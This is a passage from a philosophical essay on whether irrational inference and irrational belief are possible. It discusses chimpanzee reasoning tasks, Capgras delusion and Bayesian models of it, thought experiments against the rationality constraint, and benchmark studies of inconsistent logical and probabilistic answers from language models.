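One answer is that a bad rule, like the boy's bad subtraction, needs good reasoning around it to count as a mistake. A mind might have a symbol that we translate as "if", but always use it to deny the antecedent and never to reason by modus ponens. We would do better to translate its thought "if it rained, the streets are wet" as "the streets are wet *only if* it rained", which makes its reasoning valid. We could call the rule invalid only if the mind used the symbol correctly elsewhere. So a built-in invalid rule still yields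 inference, but it is doubtful that a mind could have only invalid rules.

### Reasoning that adds no beliefs

The argument that nothing can infer irrationally also relies on the premise that inference generates beliefs. The detective who supposes that the butler did it is a counterexample, and Wright adds that people also reason from statements they think are false, to show that something absurd follows. He proposes that inference leads to *acceptance*, and that supposing something counts as accepting it within a limited context. While the detective keeps up the supposition, she accepts that the butler was in the pantry at nine. She may then conclude that if the butler did it, he was in the pantry at nine, and this conclusion is an ordinary belief.

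Some reasoning leaves a person with fewer beliefs than before. Boghossian allows that an inference may end with someone losing a belief, holding it more or less firmly, or holding it for a different reason. Suppose the person who remembers last night's rain looks out and sees dry streets. Her reasoning might lead her to conclude that it didn't rain, or just to stop believing that it did, without deciding whether she dreamed the rain or the streets have dried.

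So inference doesn't always generate beliefs. But the argument could still work with the weaker claim that anything that makes inferences has beliefs. An inference that leads someone to drop a belief fits this claim, because she must have had the belief to drop it.

### Toddlers, dogs and chimpanzees

If inferring requires a thought about what supports what, young children and animals may be unable to infer anything. In Boghossian's example, Jack is playing hide-and-seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so he looks behind another. Boghossian counts this as inference. He says that children understand the word "so" early on, and guesses that they have some notion of one thing following from another by the age of three or four.

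Boghossian excludes animals because he doubts that they could have thought otherwise, and machines because we hold their designers, builders or users responsible for what the machines do. The piping plover, for example, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for an animal that has proved harmless. On his view, the bird's change of behaviour depends on what it has learned, but it isn't inference in the sense that matters for judging how well someone reasons.

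Smithies objects that this excludes too much. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" knows who is there, and it is hard to see how she could know this without inferring it. Dogs seem to make such inferences too. We don't blame toddlers or dogs for their beliefs or their actions, yet they still act for reasons. Smithies concludes that responsibility requires an ability to reflect on one's reasons, but that inference doesn't. This seems right, and it explains why we treat a three-year-old's mistakes differently from an adult's without denying that she made them by reasoning.

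The two-cup task tests whether apes make inferences. An ape sees two empty cups before a screen hides them. The experimenter puts food behind the screen, removes the screen and shows the ape that one cup is empty. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, reports a recent version in which chimpanzees chose the other cup in 95% of trials, and 14 of the 16 animals did clearly better than chance. They behaved as if they had reasoned that the food was in one of the two cups and, since it wasn't in the empty one, it was in the other.

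The chimpanzees may simply have guessed that the food was in the left cup, seen that the cup was empty, and guessed again, without thinking that the food *must* be in the right one. To test this, the same researchers hid one piece of apple in a cup that stood alone and another in one of a pair of cups. Only the single cup was certain to hold food, but the chimpanzees chose it 51% of the time, close to the 50% that the researchers set as chance. The researchers doubted that the animals had used logic even with two cups.

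Melis thinks this conclusion goes too far. With three cups, the ape has to do more than make a deduction. It has to compare a certainty with two even chances, which apes find hard. People who fail a university logic quiz can still make simple deductions. He also questions the 50% figure for chance, since the animals were choosing among three cups. If chance was one in three, 51% looks like partial success.

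The two-cup results don't show whether chimpanzees deduce, but they may be inferring even if they aren't deducing. Either way, an ape changes its view of where the food is because of what it has seen. By Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition, this wouldn't be inference if the ape thinks in pictures, because pictures lack the right kind of structure. That definition seems too strict if the aim is to separate the ape from the gloomy man. The ape's new view depends on evidence about the food, whereas the man's gloomy thought about suffering doesn't depend on any evidence from his fun.

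Melis offers an account of taking that such a creature could satisfy, on which its conclusions must depend on its premises in a way that generally serves to keep its picture of the world accurate and coherent. His example of someone who fails this condition is Sam, who hates Real Madrid. Sam hears that Barcelona won and concludes that Real Madrid lost. The two teams were playing each other, so her evidence is excellent, but she hasn't drawn her conclusion from it, because she would have concluded the same thing from almost anything she heard.

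Melis appeals to feelings of being right or unsure to explain what taking is like for the creature itself. Shea, who also discusses the gloomy man, gives feelings of reliability a similar role. In some experiments, people and animals have to say whether a pattern on a screen is dense or sparse, and they lose time if they answer wrongly. When they can skip a question, they mostly skip the borderline ones. They seem to notice their own uncertainty, and they can do so without forming any belief about their reasoning. Melis argues that such a feeling doesn't start Carroll's regress, because its content isn't a premise or principle. The feeling can also be wrong. People who have never studied logic may feel as sure of an invalid inference from an "if" statement as of a valid one, so a creature that relied on such feelings could infer badly without ever thinking about what supports what.

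## A patient who believes his wife is an impostor

After a car crash, a British teacher named Alan Davies became convinced that his wife, Christine, had died in it and that the woman living with him was an impostor. He sued the other driver for the distress and won. A psychiatrist told the court that Davies had Capgras delusion, the belief that a double has replaced someone the patient knows well. Ellis and Lewis (2001), who describe the case, warn that some patients are prepared to kill the supposed impostor.

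The boy at the lemonade stand will correct his mistake when a customer points it out, but people with Capgras delusion usually keep their belief whatever their families tell them. If any real people are too irrational to count as believing what they say, these patients should be among them.

People with this delusion can be sensible about everything else. Hirstein and Ramachandran's *Capgras syndrome* (1997) describes DS, a 30-year-old man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He had recovered his speech and intelligence, but said of his father, "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't." He was surprised that anyone would want to pretend to be his father, and suggested that his real father might have hired the man to take care of him. When his parents telephoned, he accepted them as his parents.

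One day DS's father walked into his room, announced he had sent the impostor to China, and introduced himself as the real father. DS accepted this at first and said the other man had gone. A week later he said the impostor was back.

### A missing response to familiar faces

When people see a face they know well, they sweat very slightly more than when they see a stranger's. They don't notice this, but an experimenter can detect it by passing a small current between two of their fingers, because sweat conducts electricity. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but still respond this way to the faces of people they know. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andy Young suggested that Capgras patients have the opposite problem, in that they recognise the face but their body doesn't respond to it as familiar.

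Ellis, Young and two colleagues tested this in *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997). They compared five Capgras patients with five psychiatric patients on similar drugs and five members of the public. Both comparison groups responded more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. They responded normally to loud tones, so the problem wasn't a general lack of response.

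Hirstein and Ramachandran tested DS on three occasions and compared him with six students. They showed each person photographs for two seconds at a time, mixing strangers with celebrities and members of DS's family. These are the average responses in microsiemens, a unit of conductance:

| Person | Familiar faces | Unfamiliar faces |
|---|---|---|
| DS, first session | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| DS, second session | 0.64 | 0.55 |
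| DS, third session | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Student 1 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Student 2 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Student 3 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Student 4 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Student 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Student 6 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

All six students responded more strongly to the familiar faces, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. It was not significant for DS in any session, but with only 15 photographs a real difference could easily fall short of significance. In the first session, his average response to familiar faces was four times his response to strangers. But in the third session he responded more to the strangers, which none of the students did.

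Other cases support the same conclusion. *Catching the imposter in the brain* (2020) describes a patient who responded more strongly to seeing their daughter than to seeing their son or a stranger, but equally to both children's voices. This matched the patient's delusion. However, *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* points out that all the evidence comes from a handful of patients.

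The missing response can't be the whole explanation. *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (Tranel, Damasio and Damasio, 1995) describes four patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They also recognised familiar faces without responding to them, yet they didn't think their relatives were impostors. This is the main reason for the two-factor theory, and *What is Capgras delusion?* (Coltheart and Davies, 2022) defends a recent version of it. According to this theory, the missing response gives the patient the idea that a stranger has replaced someone familiar. Other people would reject the idea, but the patient believes it because his ability to evaluate hypotheses is also impaired.

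### How likely is an impostor?

It is natural to assume that the patient reasons badly from the start. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton (2009), in *Abductive inference and delusional belief*, argued that his first step is perfectly rational. They used Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for changing one's confidence in a hypothesis when new evidence comes in. To compare two hypotheses, one multiplies how likely they were beforehand by how well each predicts the evidence:

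P(stranger | evidence) / P(wife | evidence) = [P(stranger) / P(wife)] × [P(evidence | stranger) / P(evidence | wife)]

Here the evidence is that the man sees a face just like his wife's and has no response to it. Suppose that beforehand he gives a probability of 1/100 to her being a stranger and 99/100 to her being his wife. Suppose also that the missing response has a probability of 999/1000 if she is a stranger and 1/1000 if she is his wife. Then the ratio is:

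(1/99) × (999/1) ≈ 10

After seeing her, he should think she is about ten times as likely to be a stranger as his wife, a probability of about 91%.

On this account, the patient goes wrong only after he forms the belief. His friends tell him that she is his wife, she wears a ring engraved with his wife's initials, and she knows things that only his wife could know. Coltheart and colleagues suggested that the patients with frontal damage also believe at first that they are seeing a stranger, but change their minds when they learn things like these. The researchers knew of no evidence, however, that these patients ever have the belief. The Capgras patient keeps his belief because he ignores the new evidence or explains it away.

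McKay, in *Delusional Inference*, objected that a probability of 1/100 is absurdly high. A man who saw his wife once a day would expect an impostor more than three times a year. McKay recalculated the result for a man who expects one about every ten years, which is still unusually suspicious. With the same formula, we can add someone who considers it a one-in-a-million event:

| Probability of an impostor beforehand | How often he would expect one | Probability after the missing response |
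|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over three times a year | 91% |
| 1 in 3,700 | every ten years | 21% |
| 1 in a million | every 2,700 years | 0.1% |

Coltheart and colleagues could reply that the missing response is even stronger evidence than they assumed, enough to make up for the low starting probability. But then it should also outweigh what the man's friends say, since he still has no response when he looks at his wife. The frontal patients would therefore remain deluded too.

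Smithies and colleagues point out that the calculation also leaves out a much better explanation, which is that the woman is his wife and a brain injury has changed how he responds to her. This predicts the missing response as well as the impostor hypothesis does, and a man who has just had a serious accident has good reason to consider it. Suppose this possibility raises the probability of a missing response to his wife from 1/1000 to 1/10. Then even if he starts by giving the impostor hypothesis a probability of 1/100, he should end up giving it about 9%.

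So the patient's first step is probably a bad one, unless he has no way to take his injury into account. McKay proposed that the second factor is a bias towards whatever best explains the latest evidence, however improbable it was beforehand. The idea comes from Stone and Young's *Delusions and brain injury* (1997). In McKay's model, where bias ranges from 0 to nearly 1, a bias of just 0.02 is enough to raise the man's confidence that his wife is an impostor from 21% to 91%.

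This also avoids a problem with timing. On Coltheart and colleagues' account, the second impairment has to begin just after the first. If it came earlier, the patient couldn't have formed the delusion, because he couldn't have taken in the missing response as new evidence either. McKay adds that someone who really couldn't revise his beliefs would never accept that the government or the weather had changed.

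Coltheart and colleagues had partly answered this by suggesting that the ability to revise beliefs is weakened rather than lost. Most odd ideas soon go away by themselves, so even a weakened ability can deal with them, but the patient's lack of response returns whenever he sees his wife. They cited a woman whose left arm was paralysed after a stroke and who believed it was her mother's. When doctors poured ice water into her left ear, which stimulates the right side of the brain, she acknowledged that the arm was hers, but two hours later the delusion had returned.

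There are other suggestions about the second factor. Parrott argues in *Bayesian Models, Delusional Beliefs, and Epistemic Possibilities* that Capgras patients also consider more things possible than other people do. Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson criticise, in *Derationalizing Delusions*, the approach of tracing delusions to impairments in general reasoning. If McKay is right, though, Capgras patients reliably make a bad inference, just as most of Wason's students did.

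### Does the patient infer?

The man may not be making an inference at all. Coltheart and colleagues think that everything before the belief is unconscious. The man doesn't know that his response is missing, and he isn't aware of looking for an explanation. The first thing he is aware of is the thought that this isn't his wife. If Boghossian is right that a person who infers must take one thing to support another, this doesn't look like inference. The missing response might simply cause the thought, as having fun causes the gloomy man's thought about suffering.

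The Bayesian calculation can't settle this. It shows what a good reasoner would conclude from the missing response, but a process that involves no reasoning could produce the same belief. DS recognised his parents on the telephone, so his belief that they were impostors depended on seeing them. But an association between seeing them and thinking of impostors would have had the same effect.

Another possibility is that the patient's experience presents his wife as someone else, and he believes what he seems to see. Smithies and colleagues doubt this, partly because it is controversial whether people can literally see who someone is, and partly because no experience could show him that someone had abducted his wife. *On abductive inference and delusional belief* still argues that the patient's conscious experience helps explain the delusion.

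People can make inferences from an extremely irrational belief, however they acquired it. DS wondered why a stranger would pretend to be his father and guessed that his father was paying the man. This is a reasonable guess if your father has disappeared and a friendly stranger is looking after you. Likewise, the Cotard patient in South Africa drew a conclusion from the belief that they were dead.

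### Is the delusion a belief?

This assumes that the delusion is a belief, which some philosophers deny. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft argue that a deluded person imagines something and mistakes the imagining for a belief.

Some evidence supports the view that Capgras patients are only imagining an impostor. Many show no concern about what has happened to the person they say is missing, and live quite contentedly with the supposed impostor. DS called his a nice guy. Patients also keep the delusion when everyone around them offers evidence against it, and it often has little connection with the rest of what they think.

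Lisa Bortolotti replies that ordinary beliefs have the same faults. People hold on to superstitions and prejudices despite the evidence, and deceive themselves. Eric Schwitzgebel describes a professor, Juliet, who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but is systematically racist in her reactions and her judgements of individuals. If a belief has to guide everything a person does, Juliet doesn't believe what she says either. Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie also defend the view that delusions are beliefs. As Smithies and colleagues summarise this defence, delusions do much of what beliefs normally do. Patients assert them sincerely, defend them and draw conclusions from them, and some become upset or aggressive towards the "impostor".

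Philosophers on both sides have usually accepted that delusions don't respond to evidence, but some now question this. Coltheart and colleagues note that some patients drop the delusion for a time. They suggest that this happens when families and doctors argue hard enough against it, and that the delusion comes back once they stop because the response is still missing. DS also changed his mind for a while when his father told him that the impostor had gone to China. This was the only news that fitted both what his father said and what DS already believed.

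Patients also make up reasons to dismiss evidence against their belief, such as small differences in how the "impostor" looks or behaves. This is bad reasoning, but someone completely insensitive to the evidence would have no need to explain it away. Patients therefore seem to respond to evidence, though weakly and badly.

The dispute matters for the rationality constraint because three plausible claims can't all be true. Delusions seem to be beliefs. If they are beliefs, they seem to fall below even minimal standards of rationality. But according to the constraint, every belief meets those standards. Currie and Ravenscroft keep the constraint and deny that delusions are beliefs. Bortolotti accepts that delusions are beliefs and rejects the constraint.

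Smithies and colleagues also reject the constraint, but they don't think delusions refute it. Bortolotti says a belief must be sensitive to evidence, connected with other beliefs and visible in what a person does. If any such connection counted, however irrational, the requirement would exclude hardly anything, so she must mean connections that make at least some sense, which is already a weak rationality constraint. And if delusions are no different in kind from superstitions, as she says, a standard low enough to allow superstitions may well allow delusions too.

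This seems right for patients like DS, who draw sensible conclusions from what they say. It is less clear for someone who insists that his wife has gone but never acts as if she had. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no fact of the matter about whether such a person believes she has gone. Wilkinson (2014) also takes a middle position. He holds that breaking some rules only makes a belief a bad one, while breaking others means it isn't a belief at all. He thinks much of what is wrong with delusions is only of the first sort, but that some of it still makes them very hard to call beliefs.

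### Beliefs that make no sense at all

Smithies and colleagues try to refute the constraint by imagining people far more irrational than any patient. Their main opponent is David Lewis, who argued that the constraint follows from the meaning of "belief".

Lewis thought that the word "belief" gets its meaning from a theory, as scientific words do. Most of us know only that gluons are whatever does the things physicists say gluons do. The theory behind "belief" is one everybody knows. It says that seeing rain usually makes people believe it is raining, and that someone who believes this and wants to stay dry will usually take an umbrella. The belief that it is raining is whatever inner state has roughly these causes and effects. Because these causes and effects are sensible, a creature whose states had nothing like them would, on Lewis's view, have no beliefs.

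Lewis allowed for exceptions. A man called Karl might believe he is a fool, even if this belief has none of its usual effects on him. It is enough that the same physical state has the usual causes and effects in most other members of his species.

Smithies and colleagues argue against Lewis in four steps:

1. Some real Capgras patients say that an impostor has replaced their wife but otherwise behave as if nothing had happened. They still believe it, because they feel convinced that it is true.
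2. Now imagine a patient who feels just as convinced, but whose feeling rests on no evidence and has no sensible effect on his actions, his reasoning or even his speech. He still believes it.
3. Imagine that all of this man's other beliefs are like this too.
4. Finally, imagine that everyone in his species is like him, or that he is a Martian who is the only member of his species.

Lewis could accept the third step, because the man might have the same physical states as saner members of his species, but not the fourth, because nobody in the Martian's species is sane. Smithies and colleagues think Lewis has no good reason to stop at the third. The Martian feels just as convinced as the man in that step, and it would be strange if whether the Martian believed something depended on what goes on in others. Lewis found this consequence uncomfortable but saw no better option.

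The argument relies on introspection. Smithies and colleagues say that you know what it is like to feel convinced of something, and that you could know this without knowing what such feelings cause. You can therefore imagine the feeling with strange effects or none, as Lewis did with pain. They claim only that we can describe mad Martians without contradiction, not that such Martians are really possible. If we can, the meaning of "belief" can't require believers to be rational.

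But introspection shows at most that we can imagine the *feeling* without its usual effects, not that the feeling is enough for belief. Schwarz, in *On Smithies, Lennon, and Samuels on irrational belief*, imagines a woman who is happy to see her husband, remembers their life together and treats him as she always has, but who feels convinced, whenever she considers it, that someone has abducted him and put an impostor in his place. If she noticed this feeling, she ought to wonder why she had it, rather than conclude that she believed in the abduction. Similarly, in déjà vu, a room feels familiar to people who know they have never been there. Smithies and colleagues could reply that familiarity is not conviction, but déjà vu does show that people can strongly feel that something is so without believing it.

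Schwarz's best objection is that the Martian's supposed belief doesn't seem to be about anything in particular. When an ordinary woman thinks that someone has abducted her husband, her thought is about *him* partly because she recognises him, remembers marrying him and would look for him if he disappeared. The Martian has no sensible connections of this kind. Even if the words "my husband has been abducted" go through his mind and he feels convinced, nothing seems to make this a belief about a husband rather than about the weather. Davidson made a similar point about ancient people who supposedly believed the earth was flat.

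Smithies and colleagues reply that feeling convinced that something is true differs from feeling convinced that it is false, so the feeling may help to determine what the belief is about. They suggest that causal links to the outside world might determine the rest of its content, but leave the details for later. Schwarz can vaguely see how an experience might give someone the concept of red, but not how it could give anyone the concept of *my husband*. Causal links wouldn't help much if the Martian's thought came up whenever he sneezed, saw a sunset or heard the number seven, because he could just as well be thinking about any of these, or about nothing.

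This is a strong objection to the last two steps but not to the second, since a man with only one irrational belief could still have many sensible thoughts about his wife. So perhaps a single belief can be completely irrational, as long as the beliefs around it are rational enough to determine what it is about.

Schwarz suggests that Smithies and colleagues could have defended a weaker claim, which cuts the connection between belief and behaviour but keeps the connections among a person's own feelings, perceptions and thoughts. It would then be easier to see how such a person's convictions could be about something, even if they never affected what she did. She could also still make inferences. The mad Martian probably couldn't, even if we granted that he had beliefs. One conviction might follow another in his mind, but only in the way the gloomy man's thoughts follow one another. Mad belief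 would therefore refute the premise that only intentional systems have beliefs, but it wouldn't be an example of an irrational inference.

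## A language model that contradicts itself about what follows

Unlike the mad Martian in the thought experiment, language models are real, and their answers are sometimes inconsistent. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions or carry out tasks. Researchers can test a model more thoroughly than they can test any patient, because they can ask it the same question hundreds of times.

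Given a question, a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, and the software picks at random in those proportions, about three in ten people who ask the question will get a "no". Researchers can often make the software pick the most probable token every time, a setting called temperature 0. Even then, according to *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), the output of models that run on companies' servers varies somewhat from run to run. Rewording a question also changes the probabilities, because the model then has different text to continue.

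### Where is Fido?

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on inferences with "if", "must" and "might". They wrote 20 examples of each inference pattern, and 20 more with invented words ("if the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled"), so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. On patterns that logicians agree about, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, got 89.5% right, while several small models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Most models did better when they wrote out their reasoning first, some by 20 percentage points. But almost all the models accepted that if the keys might be upstairs and might be downstairs, they might be both upstairs and downstairs.

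Some models also gave verdicts that can't all be right. Consider these three inferences:

1. Fido might not be in the garden. So it's not the case that Fido must be in the garden.
2. Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. It's not the case that he must be in the garden. So Fido is inside.
3. Either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden. He might not be in the garden. So Fido is inside.

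The GPT-4 models accepted the first two inferences and rejected the third. But anyone who accepts the first two can get from the premises of the third to its conclusion. Inference 1 turns "he might not be in the garden" into "it's not the case that he must be in the garden". Inference 2 then yields "Fido is inside".

The models' mistake was probably accepting inference 2. Suppose Fido is either inside or in the garden, and we have no idea which. Then it seems right to say that either he is inside or he must be in the garden, and also that it isn't true that he must be in the garden. But we can't conclude that he is inside. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralised from a valid pattern, "either P or Q; not Q; so P", which inference 2 resembles more closely than inference 3 does. Philosophers disagree about whether inference 2 is invalid, but the models were inconsistent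 either way, because anyone who thinks it valid should also accept inference 3.

The researchers also asked all three questions in one conversation, to check whether the models contradicted themselves only because each question had come in a separate conversation. The leading models still contradicted themselves much of the time, and how often depended on the order of the questions.

### Newer models

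Models that write out their reasoning have since become very good at simple logic. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four models trained to do this. The models made almost no mistakes where textbook logic and everyday judgement agree. For example, they rejected the step from "it must be raining or snowing" to "it must be raining".

These models disagreed with everyday judgement where textbook logic does. For example, they nearly always accepted that "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" follows from "2 + 2 does not equal 5". Textbook logic allows this because it treats "if P, then Q" as meaning "not P, or Q", and one model made this substitution in its written reasoning. Holliday and colleagues think that "if" doesn't mean this in English, so they would call the answer a mistake. But a model that always follows the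 textbook rule isn't contradicting itself, unlike the GPT-4 models in the Fido case.

Newer models can still do very badly when they answer without writing out their reasoning. In *Same Formulas, Different Semantics*, Andrieu and Sileo (2026) wrote pairs of problems with the same premises and conclusion but different background assumptions, so that the conclusion followed in only one problem of each pair. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% when it answered directly and 88.1% on the same problems when it reasoned first. Like the chess player who misses a winning move for lack of time, it could find the right answers but needed extra steps to do so.

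In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models about the word "probably", turning written reasoning off or down where they could. A typical question was whether someone who will probably be at the party might be there. A model could get many answers right by always saying "yes", so they scored each model separately on questions where "yes" was correct and questions where "no" was correct, and kept the lower score. Only nine models beat the 50% expected from random guessing.

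Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer 79% of the time to questions that began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 18% of the time when the researchers wrote "not correct" and "not valid" instead. This drop doesn't necessarily show bad logic, because in English "Is it not correct that he might come?" often invites the listener to agree. The model may have answered a different question from the one the researchers meant, as some of Wason's students may have done.

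A similar reversal happened with a version of the Linda problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes tests of Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev was asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. It was right all 500 times with the original problem and wrong all 500 times with an edited version. Random variation can't explain this, but Jev may have learned the answer to a famous puzzle without learning the rule behind it.

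The best models do much better on a more demanding test of probability. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models sets of records to judge. In one case, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and each newspaper is either careful or careless. The records imply a probability of 0.258 that the *Vigoum Gazette* is careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if it is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must then be:

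0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

If a model gave these figures for the parts but a 40% chance that the plant would close, it would contradict itself. Potash asked for each figure in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by an average of less than two percentage points from the totals implied by their other answers.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from inconsistent judgements. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem, but many of Gemini's persisted across all three wordings. The difference between the models resembles Cohen's distinction between a slip and a faulty competence, although a gap that persists across three wordings might still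 disappear if the model reasoned differently.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

A model that is usually right may still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between accuracy and reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

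The first measure is the share of single answers that are right, and the five best models scored between 96% and 98%. The second is the chance that a model gets all four variants in a group right four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on the second measure.

One mistake can greatly lower the second score. Suppose a model gives 23 right answers and one wrong answer to the questions in a group. Its score for single answers is 23/24, or 96%. For the question it once got wrong, only five of the 15 ways to choose four of its six answers leave out the mistake. The model's score for the whole group is therefore 5/15, or 33%.

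If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The models reached 86% because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. When one of the better models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one of the four variants, so it seldom lacked the ability the group was meant to test.

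These figures are limited evidence about inference, because about 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, and miscounting mugs isn't a reasoning error. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the models would fail less often on ordinary questions. People got only 91% right on a single try, even though the exam left out questions that fewer than three of four people had solved. Nobody tested people on repeats and variants, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

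Some of the mistakes look like slips in the answer rather than in the reasoning. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake in a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one. Similarly, the boy at the lemonade stand might have correctly worked out 13 cents in change but handed over too little because two pennies stuck to his palm.

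### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

To say that a model has inconsistent beliefs, we need to know what it believes and how strongly. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, proposed a measure that uses the probabilities of its next words. One asks, "Is it the case that *p*?", adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing ("yes", "sure", "indeed") and does the same for all the ways of disagreeing. The strength of the model's belief in *p* is then:

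agree / (agree + disagree)

This leaves out replies that do neither, such as "As an AI, I can't discuss that". Suppose a model gives these probabilities when someone asks about a dam:

| Question | Agree | Disagree | Other replies | Strength of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that the dam will break? | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.7 |
| Is it the case that the dam will not break? | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 |

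This model is inconsistent because the two strengths, 0.7 and 0.6, add up to 1.3. By the laws of probability, they must add up to 1, because the dam will either break or not break. If the software picks words at random, the model will also sometimes say that the dam will break and sometimes that it won't. That alone isn't inconsistent, since a person who is 70% sure of something isn't certain either.

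Someone with these beliefs would accept a pair of bets that together are bound to lose money. She would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the dam breaks, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. She would spend $1.30 and get back $1 either way.

Hofweber and colleagues rely on a different argument, about accuracy. They count a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and score a set of beliefs by adding up the squared distance of each belief from the correct value. A lower total is better.

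| Strengths of belief | Total if the dam breaks | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth whatever happens to the dam. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any set of beliefs that breaks the laws of probability has an alternative like this. So anything that aims at the truth has a reason to obey those laws.

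In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) made nearly the same measurement on a real model, Qwen3.8-27B, with written reasoning turned off. They asked whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The model leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs, and towards "yes" on both in only 4. But when they asked it to write its probabilities as numbers, it leaned towards "yes" on both in 47 pairs and "no" on both in 10.

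This is a problem for the measure of belief. Qwen believes too little if its next-word probabilities show what it believes, and slightly too much if the numbers it writes do. Hofweber and colleagues chose next-word probabilities because they come from inside the model and exist for any statement. That makes them convenient, but it doesn't show that they are the model's beliefs. The inconsistency may also be limited to certain models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

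### Breaking a norm and falling outside it

Hofweber and colleagues call a toaster *arational*, meaning neither rational nor irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because she breaks norms that do apply to her. So before we conclude from a model's conflicting answers that it is irrational, we have to show that it has beliefs that ought to be consistent.

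Hofweber and colleagues think that whether a language model has beliefs depends on how developers trained it. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely *imagining* that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. Developers first train a model only to predict text, and at that stage its internal states are good or bad according to how well they help it predict. Even if these states represent the world, they aren't beliefs, because they can help the model predict text without being true. They don't need to be consistent either. Many pages on the internet contradict one another, so a model that gave a high probability both to a statement and to its negation might be predicting that text accurately.

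Later training can change this. When people rate a model's answers and reward truthful ones, being true becomes part of what its states are for. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that connecting the model to the world through a camera, or training it on text that someone has selected for its truth, could have the same effect. Such a model may have beliefs, and if it does, they ought to be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

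They admit that raters reward what the raters *think* is true, which may not be close enough to rewarding what is true. More strangely, their view implies that a model trained on text that merely happened to be true would have no beliefs, while an identical model would have beliefs if someone had chosen the same text because it was true. Lewis's view was similarly odd, because it made a Martian's beliefs depend on what went on in the rest of its species. Anyone who thinks that belief depends on what a system can now do will reject both views.

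Hofweber and colleagues also see a difficulty in blaming a model that is subject to the norms. If a model trained for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have succeeded in learning from contradictory text. But they hold that the norm of coherence applies to a model however it reached its present state. If so, a model that contradicts itself because of the text it learned from still breaks the norm. Similarly, a woman whose parents told her contradictory stories may have a good excuse for believing both, but her beliefs are still inconsistent.

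The distinction also shows what is wrong with requiring believers to be perfectly rational. If they had to be, a system would lose its beliefs as soon as it contradicted itself. The norm of coherence would then no longer apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to a toaster, so nothing could ever violate the norm.

### Comparison with human inconsistency

Holding models to a standard that people don't meet would be unfair. People's reasoning also depends on wording. Wason's students did badly with letters and numbers but well with envelopes and stamps. Some students agreed that a card broke the rule but still denied that they had needed to look at it, which is as odd as anything the GPT-4 models concluded about Fido.

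Models and people do badly on different tasks. On the candidate questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did worst on tasks with pictures, which people found easiest. On Stich's account, this difference makes it harder for us to describe a model's mistakes in terms of belief, because we can't easily imagine making them. But a creature that recognises large primes at a glance and struggles with subtraction isn't less rational than we are just because its mistakes are unfamiliar.

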